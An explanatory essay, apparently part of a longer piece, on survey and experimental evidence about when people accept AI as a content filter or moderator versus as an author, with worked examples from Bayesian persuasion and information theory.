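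Answers also depended on the task. Some 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with AI translation, which are also the main uses that Wikipedia's ban allows. Fewer were comfortable with AI rewriting a story for different audiences (30%), creating a realistic image where no photograph exists (26%), or acting as an artificial presenter or author (19%). More people accepted AI spelling correction (55%) than "some help from AI" (43%), even though spelling correction is a kind of help. Some people evidently imagine more than proofreading when the help is unspecified.

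The 2026 edition added Australia, Finland and Norway, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 12% of respondents were comfortable with wholly AI news and 19% with AI news under some human oversight. Because the countries changed, the difference between 21% and 19% is not evidence of a decline. People preferred human involvement in every country, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. (The article is itself an example of AI news with human oversight, since AI drafted it and an editor revised it.)

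Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that the share of people in the original six countries who use AI weekly rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Greater familiarity has not yet made people noticeably more comfortable with AI-made news.

### From algorithm aversion to a theory of when people want AI

Psychologists were studying the dislike of machine judgment long before ChatGPT. It is usually called algorithm aversion, a name that comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes in its forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster. They were more forgiving when a person made similar mistakes.

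Later work found that people do not always dislike algorithms, and researchers began asking when they do. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. In the same year, according to Nakano and colleagues' summary, Castelo and colleagues found that people accepted algorithms more readily for objective tasks, such as predicting the stock market, than for subjective ones, such as recommending a romantic partner. In 2022 Longoni and Cian argued that people trust AI recommendations more for practical purchases than for pleasurable ones.

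The 2015 explanation, which depends on people seeing an algorithm make mistakes, does not account for the disclosure penalty. Participants read the same ChatGPT story under either an AI label or a human label, so those who saw the AI label had not seen the model make any more mistakes than the others had.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) offers a more general account, the capability-personalization framework. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, Qin and colleagues pooled more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans at some task. Coders rated whether people think AI is more capable than humans at each task and whether people think the task needs personal treatment. Under the framework, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable and think personal treatment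 is unnecessary. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

The results are in a standard unit called Cohen's d:

d = (average rating of AI − average rating of humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread, so d = −0.2 means that AI's average is a fifth of a typical spread lower. In one version of the analysis, Qin and colleagues divided the tasks at the median on each scale and obtained these averages:

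| | Personal treatment less necessary | Personal treatment more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Only the top left cell is positive. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of AI is higher than a random rating of a human about 56% of the time when d = +0.20, and about 31% of the time when d = −0.70. When Qin and colleagues divided the tasks differently and left out eight outlying results, the lowest average rose from −0.70 to −0.47, but the signs stayed the same. They also tried sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they are, but no combination of the two reliably identified the tasks where people prefer AI.

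MIT Sloan reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want personal treatment, even though AI does these at least as well as people. They also resist it for running an experiment on human participants, where personal treatment matters less but they doubt AI's ability.

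A spam filter probably belongs in the same category as the sales forecast, because it handles more mail than any person could and nobody needs it to be sensitive. But recommending films is also filtering, and people resist AI there. Screening job applications is filtering too, and a recruiter may see it as impersonal work that AI does well, while applicants feel it is very personal. The framework implies that people would accept an impersonal author, such as a program that corrects spelling, and reject a filter that judges them personally. It therefore does not sort AI neatly into accepted filters and rejected authors.

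The framework has two weaknesses as an explanation of attitudes to AI writing. The newest papers in the analysis date from 2022, so hardly any participants could have used ChatGPT, and people's views of what AI can do have changed since then. It is also unclear in what sense a short story requires personal treatment, since it is not tailored to its reader. MIT Sloan describes the condition more broadly, as a need for human sensitivity or a personal approach. That description covers fiction, but it is vaguer and easier to fit to any result. If fiction does meet the condition, the framework can explain why articles about AI's impressive abilities failed to reduce the penalty, since capability alone would not be enough.

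Another pooled analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a modest average effect of d = −0.21. On the same bell-curve assumption, a random rating of AI would be higher than a random rating of the alternative about 44% of the time. One would expect an average of this size from a mixture of tasks where people want AI and tasks where they do not. Resistance was strongest towards robots and weaker towards AI assistants and plain algorithms. It was also weaker in more realistic studies, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate it.

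Zehnle and colleagues also found that the aversion had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years. The decline was clearest in judgments of competence and performance, while most of the experiments by Raj and colleagues measured how appealing people found a story. The penalty on creative writing could therefore persist, because people may come to believe that AI writes well and still enjoy its stories less.

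### Authenticity or effort

One explanation for why readers enjoy a story less when they think AI wrote it is that they value authenticity. They believe a text should express what a person really felt, thought or lived through, and AI has no such life to draw on. Readers may also value the work that went into a text, and they assume that writing with AI takes little effort.

Raj and colleagues tested whether authenticity explains the lower ratings by asking participants how authentic a text seemed. Among people who gave the same answer, the AI label made no significant difference to the ratings in any experiment that included the question. The University of Michigan describes readers as finding machine work "relatively inauthentic and therefore less worthy of their appreciation". Another explanation, that AI authors threaten people's sense of human identity, failed the same test.

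Perceived effort could also explain the penalty in three of the early experiments, where participants rated how much effort a text had taken. Once the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the AI label's harm disappeared or even turned into an advantage. The case for authenticity is that it worked in more experiments and is a simpler explanation of them all.

This kind of test cannot settle whether people mark a story down because it seems inauthentic. The same people rate the story and its authenticity after seeing the same label, so someone who dislikes the story may call it inauthentic for that reason. The models that Haverals and Martin studied readily produced reasons to fit a label, although people may do this less.

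The comments that Nakano and colleagues collected better separate the two explanations, effort and authenticity. Complaints about effort came mostly from readers who thought AI had done at least half the work (77 of 103), and they were most common for imaginative and reflective writing. Complaints about sincerity were most common for personal letters and persuasion, where some readers objected even when the disclosed AI share was only 10% or 20%. This suggests that people object to heavy use of AI because it shows too little effort, and to almost any use of it in an apology or a letter to a friend because it makes the writing less authentic.

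Neither explains the most common complaint, that the author of a factual text was no longer credible. Readers of an encyclopedia entry have little reason to care whether it is heartfelt, but they need it to be right and cannot easily tell whether anyone checked it.

These causes apply much less to filters. People don't expect a spam filter to be sincere or to have worked hard, and a user who finds a message in the wrong folder can see the mistake at once. So part of the asymmetry may come from what people want from writing rather than from a general attitude to AI.

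### Ratings and behaviour

People may say they value an AI story less and still read it. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people part of a short story under a human or an AI label, and asked how much money they would pay and how much work they would do to read the rest. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story, but it did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish it, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing. Similarly, in one experiment by Raj and colleagues, the label had no significant effect on whether people would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text.

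Readers who do not know the source often like AI writing as much as human writing. Besides their own result, Haverals and Martin cite a study in which readers could not tell AI poems from those of acclaimed poets and preferred the AI poems. GPT-4 is now old, and later models may do even better. But people in such tests usually judge a single short text, so their ratings don't reflect the problem Wikipedia reviewers complained of, which was a flood of drafts that each needed checking.

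Many people also use AI themselves while disliking it in others' work. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 34% of respondents had used generative AI in the past week, and 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Even if everyone in the 12% had used AI that week, at least 22% of respondents had used it without being comfortable with such news. Similarly, 21% had used AI that week to create media, so at least 9% had done so without being comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

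These people are not necessarily inconsistent. Someone who has AI draft an email knows what they meant to say and can correct the draft before sending it. The recipient cannot tell whether the sender meant every sentence, or even read the draft.

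## What acceptance of AI filters consists of

People who rate an AI story lower know from a label that AI wrote it, but filtering is seldom disclosed. A reader scrolling through a feed gets no notice of the posts that a program left out, so the reader's silence could mean several things.

A reader may approve of a filter, distrust it but be resigned to it because there is no practical way to refuse it, or not know that it exists or how much it does. The same person can approve of the spam filter, resent the feed ranking and know nothing of a rule that hides certain posts.

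Approval, resignation and unawareness would each leave different evidence. If people approve, those who know about a filter should rate it well, or keep it on when they could turn it off. If they are resigned, they should express distrust but keep using the service. If they are unaware, they should be surprised to learn of the filter, and it matters whether their opinion of the service then changes.

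People can also approve of filtering without approving of AI as the filter. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll of 1,133 American adults, 56% thought the major social media platforms do not regulate posts strictly enough, and only 7% thought they were too strict. The question did not mention AI. Verasight's *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low* (2025) reports that when 1,000 Americans were asked how far they trust AI to identify misinformation and stop its spread, 67% answered not much or not at all and 28% somewhat or a great deal. Many Americans therefore seem to want more filtering but doubt the AI that would have to do most of it.

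### Experiments that change only the moderator

Researchers test for approval by adapting the method that measures the disclosure penalty. They show every participant the same removed post and vary only who is named as the moderator.

The largest such experiment is *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021). In April 2020 it showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or profanity, followed by a notice that the platform had removed it. The notice named the moderator as an employee (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or as an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices gave no explanation, others linked to the platform's guidelines, and others gave the specific reason for the removal. Participants then rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales.

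Whether the moderator was human or an algorithm made no significant difference to how fair, legitimate or trustworthy people found the moderation. Gonçalves and colleagues had expected people to see the algorithm as less transparent, but on average they saw it as slightly more so:

| Explanation in the notice | Transparency, algorithm | Transparency, human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
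| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

The algorithm's advantage is a quarter of a point and appears only when the notice gives no explanation. This may be because people assume a program follows a fixed rule, whereas an employee who gives no reason might have acted on a whim. Once people have the reason, they no longer need to guess from the type of moderator. The notice with a link to the guidelines lowered people's ratings of the outcome's fairness compared with no explanation, mostly when the algorithm had sent it.

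The type of content removed affected people's fairness ratings far more than whether a person or a program removed it. Americans rated the removal of hate speech 1.24 points fairer than the removal of profanity, the Dutch 1.13 points and the Portuguese 0.80. Gonçalves and colleagues found no sign that people preferred a human moderator for hate speech. They had also predicted this preference, because recognising hate speech takes context and empathy, while a program can spot a swear word.

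The experiment was an easy test for the algorithm, however. Early work on algorithm aversion found that people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but every removed post in this experiment was offensive, so participants never saw ModerHate make one. The participants were also bystanders, not people whose own posts had been removed. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2019 study of such people by Jhaver and colleagues, which found that users' later posting did not depend on whether a program or a human volunteer had explained the removal, though people can keep posting while resenting the moderator.

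Wang and Kim tested how 478 people responded to the removal of hate speech by AI, a human, or the two together. People trusted and accepted the decisions equally in all three cases. When the notice explained the removal, people trusted a joint decision more than one by a human alone if the hate speech targeted Muslims, but not if it targeted gay people. Because the effect appeared for only one of the two groups, it is weak evidence for joint moderation in general.

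### When people disagree about the decision

Most disputes over moderation concern posts that some users want to keep. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose such posts, picking nine on which people's opinions were widely and evenly split from 58 real Facebook posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four of the nine, each with a random decision to remove the post or leave it up. They told each user that one decision came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of users.

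After each decision, participants answered five questions about satisfaction, trust, fairness and whether Facebook should use this kind of moderator. The answers add up to a score from 5 to 25 for perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people think a decision-maker is trustworthy, fair and entitled to decide. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. The algorithm scored 0.8 points lower than the paid contractor, but with so few participants, that gap could easily be due to chance.

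Agreement with the decision had a larger influence than the choice of moderator. Each step up in agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. The ranking of the moderators also depended on the question. When asked which of the four was the most fair and impartial, 51% chose the algorithm and 9% the contractor. When asked which they trusted most, 41% chose the experts and 30% the algorithm, while 34% trusted the algorithm least. Some said they would accept the algorithm under conditions such as human oversight. People evidently want more than impartiality from a moderator, since they can believe a program has no political agenda and still doubt that it understands the post.

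The researchers' small sample came from an online work platform, but a national survey experiment with 3,000 Americans gave a similar ranking. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked who should decide whether a post is harmfully misleading. According to *Essays on Content Moderation Interventions for Addressing Online Misinformation*, an MIT thesis that includes the study, people rated juries of experts as more legitimate than juries of laypeople or a computer algorithm. Participants rated the moderators for cases in which the participants would disagree with the decision, which was a stricter test than that of Gonçalves and colleagues. The press release, *Public opinion on who should do content moderation* (2025), adds that large juries could match the experts if they were politically balanced or nationally representative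 and their members met a minimum standard of knowledge. This option is hard to scale, because a jury cannot review billions of posts.

Both American studies predate platforms' large-scale use of LLMs for moderation, and most research covers rich Western countries. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment in which 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan judged the moderation of morally, emotionally and politically charged content. The moderator was an algorithm, a person, a government agency or a civil society organisation. As in Pan and colleagues' study, agreement with the outcome raised perceived legitimacy most consistently, while the type of moderator had little effect in either country.

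The TikTok experiment also varied whether users could appeal a decision. When users agreed with an algorithm's decision, the right to appeal raised the algorithm's legitimacy to the highest level in the study, but when they disagreed, its legitimacy dropped sharply, even though appeals are meant to help people who disagree. One explanation is that offering an appeal reminds people who think the algorithm is wrong that it can make mistakes.

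These experiments support one part of the asymmetry. Naming AI as the author lowers a story's rating by about 6% on average, while naming an algorithm rather than an ordinary employee as the moderator has no measurable negative effect. However, the employee or contractor is a low standard of comparison. In Pan and colleagues' study, 46% named the contractor as the least impartial of the four moderators. Approval of AI moderators is mostly a belief that they are no worse than the people they replace.

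### Agreement without knowing who decided

If agreement with the outcome matters so much, a filter could win acceptance by making the decisions users would have made. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared users' judgments with real decisions from the comment sections of the news portal AOL. OpenWeb, the company that runs those sections, had 863 registered users judge comments that its AI system and its professional moderators had already handled. Ten of the comments were uncivil, two in each of five categories such as violence and hate speech. The users did not know what the AI or the moderators had decided.

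Users would have left up 66% of the uncivil comments. The AI had chosen to publish seven of the ten comments, and the professionals had chosen to publish five. Users agreed with the AI 64.7% of the time and with the professionals 54.3%.

Much of that difference comes from how lenient each moderator was. A moderator who published seven comments in ten at random would agree with these users on 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30, or about 56% of decisions. One who published five in ten at random would agree on 50%. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

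AI: (64.7 − 56.4) / (100 − 56.4) ≈ 0.19

Professionals: (54.3 − 50.0) / (100 − 50.0) ≈ 0.09

Both values are low, since zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About six of the ten percentage points separating the AI from the professionals arise because the AI was nearly as permissive as the users. The rest arise because it chose comments more like the users did.

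The comparison rests on little material, since the AI and the professionals disagreed on only four of the ten comments. The majority of users sided with the AI on three of those. The AI's decision was also provisional, because a professional checked each comment it published. Barnoy warns that being closer to users' opinions does not make the AI more legitimate or accurate. Professionals, unlike users, have to apply a policy and manage the company's risk. In over a third of their decisions to leave a comment up, users said it was toxic, but not enough to remove.

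Newer models may come even closer to human judgment. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared 1,854 Americans with six AI models that reason before answering. Both were shown the same pairs of posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy resembling that of X. The time people took and the amount of text the models generated while reasoning varied similarly with the difficulty of the choice. A model that reasons at greater length about the cases people find difficult could pass those cases to a human reviewer, the arrangement that people in these experiments tend to trust. The study does not show whether users would accept the models' verdicts if they knew that AI had made them.

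### Use without approval

Researchers can tell participants in an experiment about a moderator, but users of a real platform cannot choose one. Email is an exception, because users can open the junk folder, see what the filter caught and move a message back. Most people who compared their inbox with the junk folder would probably keep the filter, so it is reasonable to count their use of it as approval. A social network has no folder for the posts that it removed or ranked too low to appear. Users who dislike its filter can leave, but they lose touch with the people who stay.

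Surveys on AI in general show that use is weak evidence of approval. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 Americans, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust the information it generates most or almost all of the time. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and governments develop and regulate AI. These people could have avoided chatbots, but a feed's ranking is much harder to avoid, so resignation is probably at least as common there, although neither poll asked about filters.

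People who won't tolerate a filter may also leave, and surveys of users then miss them. Wikipedia's editors are content with ClueBot NG, but Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Halfaker and colleagues that names automated moderation tools as one likely cause of falling participation on the site. Some newcomers may have left without complaining after the tools undid their first edits.

### Not knowing that a filter exists

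In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users about the News Feed, which an algorithm had been sorting for years. Twenty-five of them did not know this. Some had noticed that a friend's posts no longer appeared and concluded that the friend was avoiding them. When the researchers showed them the posts the algorithm had left out, their first reaction was surprise and anger.

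By the end of the study, however, most participants were satisfied with their feeds, and when the researchers contacted them again months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before they knew about the algorithm. Learning about it also made them feel more in control, and they used Facebook more actively. With 40 participants, the share who had been unaware is only a rough estimate, but the follow-up shows people moving from unawareness to something closer to approval. It might equally be resignation, since they could not turn the algorithm off.

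People have since learned that algorithms rank feeds, but many do not know how. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 53% of American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Later polls tend to ask about AI as something people see. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), 80% say they see AI on social media at least sometimes, and 16% say they never or almost never do. People who answer "never" are probably thinking of AI-made pictures and posts, because an algorithm ranks the feed of nearly everyone on a major social network. As public discussion of AI has come to centre on chatbots, people may have become less likely to think of a ranking algorithm as AI.

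Other users suspect filtering that they cannot confirm. Platforms sometimes show a post less often without telling its author, which is known as shadowbanning. In a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them. Some were surely wrong, since posts also get little attention when people find them uninteresting. Gonçalves and colleagues note that a lack of transparency leads to such misconceptions about moderation. Hiding the filtering thus keeps most people from objecting to it, but leads a minority to object to filtering that may not have happened.

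### Errors that only the blocked person sees

Filters also go unnoticed because readers don't see the good posts they wrongly remove. Suppose that each post on a forum appears in 100 members' feeds, and that one day the filter wrongly removes ten good posts and lets through ten bad ones. The bad posts appear in feeds 1,000 times in total, but the good posts appear in none, so only their authors could notice the mistake, provided that the forum tells them.

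The members who would have read the missing posts have nothing to compare their feeds with. Each sees about 100 posts that day and would at most miss one now and then. Even when the forum leaves a notice that a moderator removed a post, readers cannot judge the decision without seeing the post. An author can complain, but other members usually hear only the author's side and may suspect that the post deserved removal. Pan and colleagues point out that the vast majority of online community members never take part in a moderation dispute.

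A filter that makes equal numbers of both errors will therefore look too lenient to almost everyone. This may partly explain why eight times as many Americans in the YouGov poll said platforms' moderation was not strict enough as said it was too strict, though many people would want stricter rules even with full information. An AI author's errors are easier to expose, because everyone who reads an invented quotation sees it, and a single reader who checks it can show the others the mistake.

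Even when a harmful post gets through, people do not mainly blame the platform that carried it. In March 2026 Verasight asked 1,000 Americans to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 12% ranked the platform first, 32% second, 34% third and 21% fourth. The title overstates this, since 45% ranked the platform first or second. Still, if people had ranked the four parties at random, 25% would have put the platform first.

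The same survey, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), asked whether a system that generates false and harmful political content should count as an autonomous speaker under free speech principles rather than as a tool that people use. 45% disagreed and 23% agreed, so more people attribute harmful AI content to a human than to the machine. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* found that about six in ten people across several countries wanted social media companies, rather than governments, to have the greater responsibility for the platforms' content policies. People can want platforms to set the rules and still blame someone else for what a user posts.

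### Where people reject AI gatekeepers

Acceptance of AI filters falls sharply when they decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. For hiring, lending, parole, college admission and the order in which patients get a medical procedure, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone. Roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI kept out altogether. Some would let it assist but not make the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

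These respondents were familiar with AI, as 72% had used a major tool and 27% used one every day. More experience with AI has not made people more accepting of its use in hiring. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people had fallen since 2023 by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but had hardly changed for hiring recommendations. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% were also unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules.

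Doubts about AI's accuracy explain only part of this. Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human does. Even then, 95% wanted a human involved. Of all respondents, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read their scans, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Wanting both can be sensible, though, if the two make different mistakes.

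Scientists have similar reservations about AI in peer review. In a 2025 survey of 348 researchers by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer of a paper they had co-authored used generative AI to write the report, and 42% if the reviewer used it only to improve the report. A reviewer's report advises the editor whether to accept the paper and also tells the authors what is wrong with it, so some of the objection may be to AI as an author, as it was when Wikipedia's editors turned down AI feedback on rejected drafts.

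People want to be told when AI is used, whether as a filter or as an author. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 77% said that schools should disclose when it evaluates students. In the University of South Carolina's AI Public Opinion Tracker from December 2025, a clear majority said that news organisations should have to disclose when they use AI to produce or edit content.

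One poll even reverses the asymmetry. YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026) gives the shares of 1,099 Americans who trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to do four things:

| Task | Trust AI |
|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% |
| Create original ideas | 38% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% |

The YouGov respondents trusted AI more to create than to judge. Their answers can be reconciled with Pan and colleagues' finding that half of Facebook users considered the algorithm the most impartial moderator. Those users were comparing it with three groups of people, and someone can think that an algorithm is biased and that a paid contractor is more biased. The YouGov question also named no task, so people asked about "unbiased decisions" may well have thought of hiring or the courts before spam.

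### Judging messages and judging people

People may let AI judge messages but not other people. The capability-personalization framework similarly predicts that people reject AI where they want personal treatment. This distinction fits the acceptance of spam filters and the resistance to AI in parole decisions. It also fits Wikipedia, where a bot is allowed to undo an edit by itself but editors insist on much stronger evidence before they block someone for using AI.

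The difference between judging messages and judging people does not explain resistance to AI in peer review, where the reviewer judges a paper, or in reading medical scans, where the AI judges an image and nobody's character or merit is in question. In both cases, as in hiring, one identifiable person can lose a great deal from a mistake. Most people lose little when a filter hides a single post, and they can write another. The size of the loss therefore separates the accepted uses from the rejected ones better than the difference between messages and people does, although the two usually go together.

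The surveys and the experiments also put people in different positions. Americans who answer a question about hiring probably imagine themselves as the applicant, while participants in the moderation experiments watched what happened to somebody else's post. Gonçalves and colleagues expect people whose posts the platform removes to be less keen on removal than bystanders are, because people tend to believe that offensive content harms others more than themselves. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask recruiters about AI in hiring, or ask people about an algorithm that had just removed one of their own posts. Recruiters might regard a program that sorts 2,000 applications much as everyone else regards a spam filter.

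Platforms also judge people by their messages. An LLM moderator may see account details along with the post, and if the platform suspends accounts after several violations, each violation brings the author closer to losing the account. To readers, the filter has sorted one message among thousands, but a small trader who finds customers through the platform may lose income with the account, and would have as much reason as a job applicant to want a person to make the final decision.

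## How a filter can shape belief, and when selecting amounts to writing

A filter affects readers as well as the people whose posts it hides. Readers form their opinion of a product or a politician partly from the items that reach them, and a filter can distort that opinion without changing any of the items.

Suppose a shop receives 100 genuine reviews of a kettle, 50 favourable and 50 critical. Its filter publishes 90% of the favourable reviews and 30% of the critical ones, so readers see 45 favourable reviews and 15 critical ones. Three quarters of the published reviews are favourable, although customers were evenly divided. Checking each review would not reveal the problem, because all of them are real. Wikipedia's editors can catch an LLM's false claim by looking up its source, but readers of these reviews would need to see the 40 missing ones to detect the skew.

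The shop may not intend this. A filter for abusive language would remove more critical reviews than favourable ones if angry customers swear more.

A reader who knows both percentages can correct for them. Dividing 45 by 0.9 and 15 by 0.3 gives 50 each, the true split. But this works only because the reader sees many reviews of the same kettle and can compare the totals, so a platform can't always make its filter harmless by publishing its policy.

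### A reader who knows the filter's policy

When people have to judge each item by itself, a filter can change their decisions even if they know exactly how it works. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in their 2011 paper "Bayesian Persuasion". "Bayesian" refers to the rule for updating a probability from evidence, which Graham's spam filter uses. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes the audience understands how the information came about and reacts rationally.

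Their example is a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

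The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it returns "guilty" for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The conviction rate rises from 30% to 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% are guilty and the prosecutor has told no lies.

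The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. The judge convicts a group only if at least half of its members are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants the group can have at most 60 members. In general, the highest rate of action is the prior probability divided by the threshold for acting, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

A filter that passes or blocks items can do the same thing. Suppose the owner of a website knows which of 100 restaurants are good. Thirty are, and people will try a restaurant if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The owner lists the 30 good restaurants and 30 of the 70 bad ones. People who know this policy will still try all 60. They would have tried 30 if the site had listed only the good ones, and none without the site.

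The site's users gain nothing from it. Without it, they would avoid all 100 restaurants and be right about 70. With it, they are right about the 30 good restaurants they visit and the 40 bad ones they avoid, which is again 70. An honest filter would make them right about all 100.

The result depends on the site keeping to its policy and on people having no other source of information, since anyone who can read reviews elsewhere is harder to steer. But the limit of 60 holds only because users know the policy. Many users of real filters do not, and most of the Facebook users in Eslami's study did not know that a filter existed. If users wrongly believed that the site listed only good restaurants, it could list any number of bad ones and they would still try them, at least until they had eaten in a few.

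Quality is usually a matter of degree, which gives a filter more ways to hide it. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) studies when a sender does best by revealing everything below a cutoff and concealing the exact value of everything above it, a policy called upper censorship. This policy is best whatever the audience believed beforehand, provided that the sender's benefit from each small increase in the audience's estimate first grows and then shrinks as the estimate rises. This happens, for example, if most people need about the same amount of convincing and few need much more or much less.

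Suppose a shop's products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and customers buy anything they expect to score at least 6. If the shop publishes every score, customers buy 40% of the products. If it publishes only scores below 2, customers know that the rest lie between 2 and 10 and average 6, so they buy all of those, which make up 80% of the products. Hiding the best scores increases sales because the excellent products raise the average of the hidden group, which helps to sell the mediocre ones, just as the guilty defendants helped to convict innocent ones.

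Kolotilin and colleagues also found that the sender should reveal less when the audience is easier to win over. If customers in the example needed an expected score of just 5.5, the shop would publish only the scores below 1. The paper applies its results to media censorship, where a government decides which news reaches the public. Ginzburg's *Optimal Information Censorship* limits the sender to revealing or hiding each fact. This sender is more like a filter than the prosecutor is, because the prosecutor could design any investigation.

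### Selection measured in bits

A filter and an author can also be compared by how much of the final text each determines. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Six such answers can single out one item from 64, because 2⁶ = 64. Choosing one item from N therefore adds at most log₂ N bits. It adds less if the choice is easy to predict, as when an editor nearly always takes the first draft.

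| Choice | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Passing one message in two | 1 |
| Printing one news dispatch in ten, roughly what Mr. Gates did | 3.3 |
| Picking the best of 64 drafts | 6 |
| Picking one post from 1,024 | 10 |
| Picking 5 sentences from an article of 100 | 26 |
| Picking one particular passage of 100 characters from random text | 475 |

The last row comes from a thought experiment. A program types at random, using the 26 letters and the space, and a filter blocks everything except one 100-character passage. Choosing each character from the 27 options takes about 4.75 bits, so selecting the whole passage takes about 475 bits. The filter only passes or blocks text that the program produces, yet it has in effect written the passage, because the random typing contributed nothing to the choice of words. Whoever built the filter must already have had the passage, or a description exact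 enough to identify it.

No real filter could work this way, because the program would have to type about 10^143 passages, on average, before the right one appeared. If the filter instead approves one character at a time, and the program tries all 27 for each position, the filter needs to check at most 2,700 characters. Either way, the filter's choices supply the same 475 bits. Filtering therefore comes closest to writing when the filter chooses among small pieces and builds on its earlier choices, much as an LLM writes one token at a time.

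The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English, which is much more predictable than random typing, carries about one bit of information per letter. A passage of 1,000 letters therefore holds roughly 1,000 bits. Someone who asks a chatbot for 64 drafts of such a passage and picks the best is much closer to an editor than to an author, because the choice supplies at most 6 of those bits, less than 1%, in addition to whatever was in the request.

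A social network makes many more choices. If someone sees 150 posts a day and the network picks each from 1,024 candidates, its choices amount to 1,500 bits a day, about as much information as 260 words of English. But the network only decides which subjects and people appear, and others choose the wording.

Bits measure how much a filter controls, not how much it changes people's minds. Before any investigation, the judge's uncertainty about a defendant is 0.88 bits. After a "guilty" result, which comes in 60% of cases, the judge considers guilt and innocence equally likely, which is one full bit of uncertainty. After an "innocent" result, the judge has no uncertainty. On average, 0.6 bits remain, so the investigation supplies only 0.28 bits per defendant. The honest investigation supplies all 0.88 bits but produces half as many convictions. A filter can therefore influence many decisions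 while determining hardly any of the words people read.

### AI search answers, summaries and refusals

Search engines used to rank web pages and leave the reading to the user. Many now put an AI-written answer above the results. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 54% had seen such an answer in the past week, ranging from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced the feature. The numbers have probably risen since. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults now see them at least sometimes.

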